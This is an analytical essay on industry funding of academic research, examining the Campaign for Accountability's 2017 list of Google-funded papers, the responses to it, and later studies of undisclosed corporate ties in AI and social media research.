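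In two other cases, the project mistakenly broke its own rule that a paper had to come after the author's first Google support. It now removed a paper that Zingales had published before his fellowship began. It had also linked James Losey's 2014 fellowship to a paper from 2011, which the database dated to 2010. An analyst was supposed to have checked these dates by hand. Losey's paper stayed on the list under the project's rule on fellowships because Pickard, a co-author, had been a fellow in 2008.

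Paul Ohm, by contrast, asked why he was not on the list. He helped direct Georgetown law school's Center on Privacy and Technology, which Google supported. The project answered that neither Google nor the centre appeared to disclose the support, and promised to add the centre. Stanford's centre named its donors on its website, as the project acknowledged. The rule on affiliation therefore included scholars at a centre that published its donors but missed those at Georgetown's, which apparently did not disclose Google's support.

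The named corrections barely change the totals. The project removed three papers, two by Bridy and one by Zingales, which shortens the list from 329 papers to 326. The corrections for Pemstein and Zingales move two more papers into the group with an acknowledgement. If the project had counted all three removed papers as undisclosed, the number without an acknowledgement falls from 216 to 211, and the undisclosed share from 65.7% to 64.7%. Adding Ohm's centre would change the figures again, but the project did not say how many papers that involved.

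The project probably made more errors than these, because it relied on authors to report them and gave them three days. It mentioned one likely source itself: some authors had acknowledged Google in the final version of a paper but not in a draft on SSRN. Still, the undisclosed share would fall below half only if the project had missed acknowledgements in at least 52 of the 216 papers it had counted as undisclosed, or almost a quarter.

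The choice of rules matters much more. Without the papers that had only indirect funding, the undisclosed share would have been 47%. Leaving out papers that authors wrote after a grant for something else could have shortened the list further, but the project did not publish a count of those. The project removed two papers in response to Bridy's complaint, and could have removed many more by applying the same principle to the rest of the list.

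### Google's reply

Google responded on the day the report was published, calling it "highly misleading". It complained that CfA had attributed to Google any work supported by an organisation to which Google belonged or had ever donated, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Ohm's case shows that this was an exaggeration, since the project had missed at least one organisation that Google funded. The CCIA was also a poor example, because it is a trade association that lobbies for its members, including Google. Jonathan Band, a lawyer who also taught at Georgetown, wrote papers for the CCIA and for NetCoalition, another group with Google as a member, while lobbying for NetCoalition on copyright. Readers of those papers had good reason to ask who had supported them.

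Google also defended the independence of the scholars it paid. It wrote that grantees often publish research it disagrees with, and named three people on CfA's list who had argued against it on antitrust, net neutrality and privacy. The computer scientist Nick Feamster, whose research Google supported, had made a similar point to The Intercept in 2016. He had described security shortcomings in the Nest thermostat, which Google owned, in a conference talk. These cases show that a grantee could criticise the company, but not how many did. CfA had acknowledged that some of the papers on its list were critical, but neither side published a count.

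Google said its grants were for "discrete pieces of research" and were not meant to shape what a scholar wrote later. If so, disclosing the money in the paper it paid for would be enough, and CfA was wrong to count later work. But some of Google's gifts were less specific. Borghi's award went towards a student's PhD, and the $400,000 privacy gifts of 2010 supported a whole field. An author with such a gift may have no single paper where the disclosure belongs.

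Google wrote that "we expect and require grantees to properly disclose our funding". Yet according to the Journal story that Fox Business carried, some of its funding letters had said only that it would "appreciate" an acknowledgement, a request that a professor could ignore without breaking any condition of the grant. The Journal did not date the letters, and Google may have become stricter after sending them, since it also wrote that it works to tighten its requirements when it finds omissions. But it did not say when the requirement began or describe any consequence for a grantee who ignored it. At best, the statement was true of Google's policy in 2017 but not of all the grants in dispute. The requirement could not apply to most of the papers with indirect funding, because their authors had no grant from Google.

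### The op-ed by Bridy and Perzanowski

Bridy and Perzanowski (2017) made the fullest public case against the report in *Academics on Google's payroll?*, an op-ed for the Los Angeles Times. They conceded that the public was right to worry about the power of companies like Google, and that the project had found "some troubling examples of undisclosed Google funding". They also agreed that authors should disclose corporate funding for a particular piece of research, and that the report should make all researchers think about their own practices.

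Their main charge was that the project had defined Google funding so loosely that it included people who had never received any. Bridy was listed for an unpaid affiliation. Others were listed for small stipends they had received as graduate students, and the project counted their later work even after they had moved to a new institution. Perzanowski described his own case as "funding-by-association", because his co-author had worked at a clinic that received settlement money.

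This fairly describes most of the rules, but not the one on co-authors. Ten days earlier, the project had explained that it did not consider Perzanowski to be Google-funded and that co-authors did not become funded authors in their later papers. The op-ed mentions neither this nor the project's removal of Bridy's papers. The two professors also wrote that the data was "awash in misrepresentations and mistakes", which is too strong for the handful of factual errors the project had admitted, though understandable if each loosely linked paper counts as a misrepresentation.

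Bridy and Perzanowski proposed judging research by its merits, whoever paid for it, and warned that corporate money would become more common as public funding declined. They worried most about the effect on expertise. They wrote that attacks like those on climate scientists were "now creeping into the contentious field of technology policy", and that journalists should think twice before repeating the conclusions of such studies. CfA had also invoked climate change, but to compare Google to the fossil-fuel companies that had paid for research to avoid regulation.

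The warning is well founded for the scholars Google had not funded. A newspaper reader who saw Perzanowski's name on the list could easily have concluded that Google had bought his opinions. But the professors who had taken Google's money without mentioning it had also given the public a reason for distrust. Not every reader can judge research on its merits. A congressional aide with an antitrust paper to read before a hearing will usually have to rely partly on who wrote it and who paid for it.

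### The argument from Oracle's money

Google and the two professors pointed out that CfA demanded disclosure but would not name its own donors. They also brought up Oracle, its only publicly known donor. Google accused Oracle of running a lobbying campaign against it, and the professors pointed to Oracle's copyright suit against Google over the programming language Java. Campaign for Accountability (2017) replied that Google always "points the finger at someone else" when others expose its behaviour, and described itself as a small non-profit facing one of the richest companies in the world. Its director, Daniel Stevens, told Press Gazette that all the underlying data was on the project's website.

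Oracle's money is a good reason to check the report, especially where CfA relied on judgement. A rival of Google would benefit from a broad definition of Google funding, and from a report that examined no other company. Besides AT&T and Verizon, the Journal named the chip maker Qualcomm, which had funded papers supporting its side of a patent dispute with Google. Google claimed that Oracle had funded "many hundreds of articles, research papers, symposia and reports", but it published no list that others could check.

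CfA's funding, however, does not change the content of genuine emails, or of Susan Creighton's letter to the FTC, and it does not affect whether the arithmetic is right. The 26% figure is mistaken regardless of Oracle's role, and that mistake made Google look better. Bridy and Perzanowski understood this and spent much of their op-ed on the method. Google gave one example of a bad rule and then turned to CfA's donors.

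In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla observed that by making its argument, Google accepted that funding can taint research. If readers needed to know about Oracle's money to judge CfA's report, they also needed to know about Google's money to judge the papers it had paid for. CfA was inconsistent too, because its project wrote in the update of 14 July that disclosing current and past funding from interested companies "should be the norm, no matter what the size of the donation", yet CfA still did not name its own donors.

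## Research on industry funding since the report, 2017 to 2026

### A critic's dismissal and a database of grants

Seven weeks after CfA published its list, a dispute at the Washington think tank New America raised a different worry, that a critic of Google could lose his job because of the company's funding. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt had given New America $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017). Barry Lynn, who ran the think tank's Open Markets programme, had been warning about monopolies for 15 years. On 27 June 2017 Open Markets posted a statement applauding the European Commission's $2.7 billion fine against Google. New America took the statement down and restored it a few hours later. On 29 June its chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. She dismissed him on 30 August, the day the New York Times reported the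 story.

The Times wrote that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter about the statement, and Lynn told her in an email that Google's reaction was the reason for the split. In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called the implication that Google had lobbied for the split "absolutely false" and accused Lynn of repeatedly ignoring the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality. Bruckner's *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* quotes at length from a later essay in which Slaughter explained that the statement had gone up before she had finished reviewing it, and that she had wanted to warn Google first. Google denied applying any pressure. New America's co-chair, Jonathan Soros, told staff that neither Google nor Schmidt had threatened the think tank's funding, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t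 Prompt Critic’s Ouster*.

The emails show that Slaughter had Google's money in mind when she dealt with Lynn's work, though they do not settle why she dismissed him. In 2016, after he organised a conference on monopolies, she told him to think about how he was "imperilling" funding for others, and mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. A think tank that worries about a donor in this way may restrain the donor's critics without being asked. CfA's method could not detect this because its list could not include papers that were never published. New America already named its donors. After the dispute it also began to disclose how much each one gave and for what purpose, Nonprofit Quarterly reported.

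In December 2019 CfA's project released a searchable database of nearly 3,000 Google grants to academics, announced in the Tech Transparency Project's *New Data* (2019). Google had already published the grants, but on pages that couldn't be searched by name. CfA included the computer scientists it had left out of the 2017 report, arguing that Google sometimes asks academics in seemingly apolitical fields to speak up for it. Most of the objections made in 2017 don't apply to the database, because it lists grants without attributing particular papers to Google funding.

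### Four computer science departments

For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to 14 large technology companies. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on the ethics or fairness of AI since 2015. Of the 33 in this group whose funding the Abdallas could determine, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. When the Abdallas also counted jobs, internships and funding for graduate study, the number rose to 32 (97%).

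The other 16 professors had not published enough information. Depending on their full records, the share with any link could range from 65% to 98%, and the share with a grant or award from 39% to 71%. The percentages for the known cases may be too high, because one line on a website is enough to establish a link, while ruling one out requires a complete CV. A summer internship twenty years earlier also counted as much as a current grant, so the 97% is weak evidence of who was funding research on AI ethics in 2021. The paper discloses that one of the Abdallas had been an intern at Google.

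Later authors have overstated these results. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, whose criticism of an AI policy proposal appears below, wrote in a caption that the "large majority" of computer science faculty had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. The Abdallas had established this for 125 of the 267 faculty members (47%) at four elite universities. They had also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI and society in Nature and Science had an author with a financial link. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, reported this as 59% of papers on AI and society in "top AI journals".

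The Abdallas used individual cases from CfA's 2017 report but not its percentages. They cited Schmidt's use of a Google-funded paper in his answers to Congress, which is well documented. They also described a George Mason professor who wrote in Google's favour and joined the FTC, "after which the FTC dropped their antitrust suit". The FTC never brought such a suit, and the order of events does not show that the professor influenced its decision. The Abdallas said, however, that they could not prove technology companies were trying to influence academia, since the evidence against the tobacco companies had come from documents disclosed in litigation.

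### Ties in social media research

The most thorough study of disclosure since the report is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), though it covers a different subject. The researchers took 295 articles from Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals and looked up all 1,210 authors in public records. They counted a tie if an author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or collaborated with its employees. The tie also had to fall within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules: three years at Nature, four at PNAS and five at Science.

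They found such a tie in 49% of the articles, but a reader could identify one from the article itself in only 20%. That includes the 8% with a company employee as an author, whose affiliation is printed under the title. Only 13% had an explicit declaration of competing interests. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

The most common tie was collaboration, followed by funding, so the 49% is not the share of articles by authors who had taken company money. A professor who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher has a tie under this definition, even if the professor wasn't paid. Some authors probably did not consider that a competing interest. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar mix of ties in articles with and without disclosures, which suggests that authors were no more likely to disclose funding than collaboration.

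The table compares their rules with those of the 2017 report.

| | 2017 report | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People and papers with a link to Google | Articles on social media in seven journals |
| Companies | Google | Meta, X, Google and Microsoft |
| Time limit | None after the author's first award | Three to five years, depending on the journal |
| Student fellowship | Counts indefinitely | Counts within the time limit |
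| Money to an author's employer or centre | Counts | Not part of the definition |
| One author with a link | Enough to include the paper | Enough to include the paper |
| Unpaid work with company employees | Does not count | Counts |
| Where a disclosure may appear | The paper | Anywhere in the article |

The most important difference is that Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose the articles before they looked for ties. This let them estimate how common ties are in these journals, which CfA could not do for policy research with its method. Their time limit would also exclude the weakest cases from 2017, but not all the disputed ones. Victor Pickard's paper came out three years after his fellowship, which is within even the shortest window.

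Only 21% of the authors had a tie, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of all years of company funding and collaboration. Almost all authors with six or more articles in these journals had a tie.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the articles. Of these editors, 34% had a tie, and they handled 35% of the articles within the journals' disclosure periods. None of the published articles mentioned the editor's tie. Editors with ties had also handled articles by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases, while the study found no such cases among the other editors. It is less certain that editors have more ties than authors do, because the researchers checked editors' CVs but relied on public records for authors. For the editors, public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding listed on their CVs, so the 49% is likely to be an underestimate.

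Their estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie somewhere in their production or review is much weaker. They found that 194 articles had an author or editor with ties. For the rest, they assumed that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named. An article by independent authors could therefore count as tied to industry because an unknown reviewer probably had ties. This definition of industry influence is about as broad as CfA's definition of funding.

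The study covers only prominent journals, and public records do not show most consulting, shareholdings or unrestricted gifts. The researchers also could not tell whether companies seek out prominent scientists or help make them prominent. They withheld their data to protect the people in it. That spared those people the kind of public listing Aaron Perzanowski had complained about, but it also means nobody can correct an entry, as Dan Pemstein did within days in 2017.

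The researchers listed their own ties to technology companies in detail. Google and Meta had paid for Jevin West's accommodation at conferences, and Google had paid for Carl Bergstrom's. West and Bergstrom had each given a paid talk at Amazon, and their research centre had received money and computing credits from Microsoft. West was also named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. Disclosing these ties is useful because readers can judge them quickly and will probably dismiss most of them.

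### How money can matter without changing minds

None of this shows that companies alter anyone's conclusions, and they may not need to if they can fund more work by scholars who already agree with them. Suppose ten scholars each publish two papers a year on a proposed rule for search engines. Three oppose the rule, seven support it, and nobody changes their mind. Opponents write 6 of the 20 papers, or 30%. A search company then gives grants to the three opponents, who hire assistants and publish four papers a year each, which raises their share to 12 of 26 papers, or 46%. If each of them also trains a student who shares their view and publishes two papers a year, opponents write 18 of 32 papers, or 56%. A congressional aide who counted papers would find a majority against the rule, although seven of the original ten scholars still support it.

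In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) consider industrial selection, in which companies fund researchers whose methods tend to produce favorable results, one of the main ways that technology companies can influence research. Jorge Contreras had described the same thing when he said that Google picks "the right people". Their example is from cardiology, where drug companies funded only the scientists whose methods tended to show that certain heart-rhythm drugs were safe. The funding often made those scientists prominent. This could have happened even if all of them were honest and disclosed every grant.

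The effect of industry funding depends on how much the money adds to a scholar's output. It should be large where research needs equipment, staff or company data, and smaller in law, where a professor can often write the paper without it. Daniel Crane wrote his paper on search neutrality without Google's grant.

A company can also fund sound research on other causes of a problem. Coca-Cola, for example, supported work on obesity and lack of exercise. A social media company could similarly fund research on why users share false stories rather than on how its platform is designed. The 2026 study found some support for this. Articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on the sharing of misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. But they were about as common as expected in work on mental health and political behaviour, where the companies also have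 much at stake. The researchers acknowledged that they could not separate selection from changes in what individual scientists chose to study.

Companies can also influence research through access to data. When Meta let outside academics study its effect on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point to uneven statistical standards. Meta's researchers had used lenient or conventional tests in studies of Facebook's benefits, while the election project applied a stricter correction. Under that correction, an apparent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was no longer statistically significant. Such corrections are a normal precaution when researchers test many outcomes, so this example does not prove bias, but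 it shows how a choice of method can favour a company without the company paying the researchers.

### AI research and AI policy

AI policy research has also faced questions about industry ties. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in a proposal for science- and evidence-based AI policy that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before taking measures that are hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, objected that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed positions at companies that regulation might affect. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Databricks and other AI companies.

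In October 2024 the proposal added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the article expressed only their personal views. The note named neither the authors nor the companies, so a legislator still could not tell from the article that someone from Meta had helped to write it. Casper and colleagues are right that this falls short of disclosure. But they go too far in calling the ties "conveniently hidden", since a founder's connection to a company is usually easy to look up and they offer no evidence of concealment. The proposal also called for incident reporting and monitoring, which AI companies might not welcome. Still, the case for disclosure is much clearer here than for most entries on CfA's list, because the authors held these positions when they gave the advice.

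Studies of technical AI papers show how common company involvement is in that field, but reveal less about policy research. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation, as did more than a third of those from 2024. They counted affiliations printed on the papers, so any reader could see these ties.

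Gnewuch and Ruas studied funding and citations in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year they covered. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Unlike CfA, which described an "echo chamber" in 2017, Gnewuch and Ruas compared company-funded papers with others. Company-funded papers cited each other slightly more than other papers cited them, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each favoured their own group more strongly. This is contrary to the "greater insularity" in the paper's full title.

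"Big Tech" in their title means any for-profit funder. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but these percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations) divided by its number of papers. That calculation favours the company-funded group because it is the smallest. They also write that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correlation is 0.133, which explains less than 2%. The medians are more reliable, but companies may fund stronger teams or release widely cited software, so the gap does not show that company funding itself leads to more citations.

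### What could be done

A fixed disclosure period would have prevented many of the arguments of 2017, because authors and critics would have known in advance how long a grant had to be disclosed. Journals would need to use the same period, since at present a scientist with a four-year-old grant from Meta must disclose it in Science but not in Nature. Law reviews mostly have no such rule, and neither did the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing. Bosten and Kleinberg suggested that the association add a simple statement or checkbox to its paper submission process. The Abdallas wanted every researcher to post all funding online, which would also cover gifts not tied to a particular paper.

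Rules alone do not ensure disclosure. *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments*, by Mesa, describes an analysis of 62 clinical trial reports from 2017 in two leading medical journals, which found that 81% of authors had failed to disclose payments from industry. Disclosure can also make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the guesses were high. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A professor writing for colleagues has a reputation to protect and may behave differently, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that disclosing funding solves the problem. Disclosure also does not address industrial selection, because readers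 cannot see the papers that unfunded scholars had no time to write.

Joe Bak-Coleman has called on journals to audit all their published social media research and correct the record where authors broke the rules, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). In their 2025 paper, he and his colleagues also proposed a shared database of conflicts of interest, along with penalties that could include mandatory retraction. An audit is worthwhile where a journal had a clear rule, but judging by the editors' CVs, public records alone would miss most company funding, so journals would need CVs or lists of grants from the companies. Retraction seems too harsh for an omitted collaboration, particularly when the researchers themselves attribute most omissions to lax norms rather than deceit.

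Independent reviewers could also distribute company money. The Abdallas raised the idea of allowing companies to give only to national funding bodies or university departments, not to individual researchers. In the example of the ten scholars, this would stop the search company from picking the three opponents, so it is the most direct answer to industrial selection. But the company could still choose the subject and stop paying if it disliked the results. The reviewers would also need the power to decide what gets funded. The tobacco industry's research council had distinguished scientists as advisers, but lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking.

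The Abdallas went further, arguing that anyone who claims to study how these companies' technology affects society should be financially independent of them. Bruckner considers it unrealistic for think tanks to refuse all corporate money, and points out that governments and foundations have interests too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also reject a complete separation, because companies control much of the data that researchers need. They would prefer more public funding and legal rights to access data, such as those in the European Union's Digital Services Act. Refusing company money is easiest for scholars who need neither the money nor the data. They include many of the law professors on CfA's list, who could write about antitrust or copyright using their university salaries and library research.
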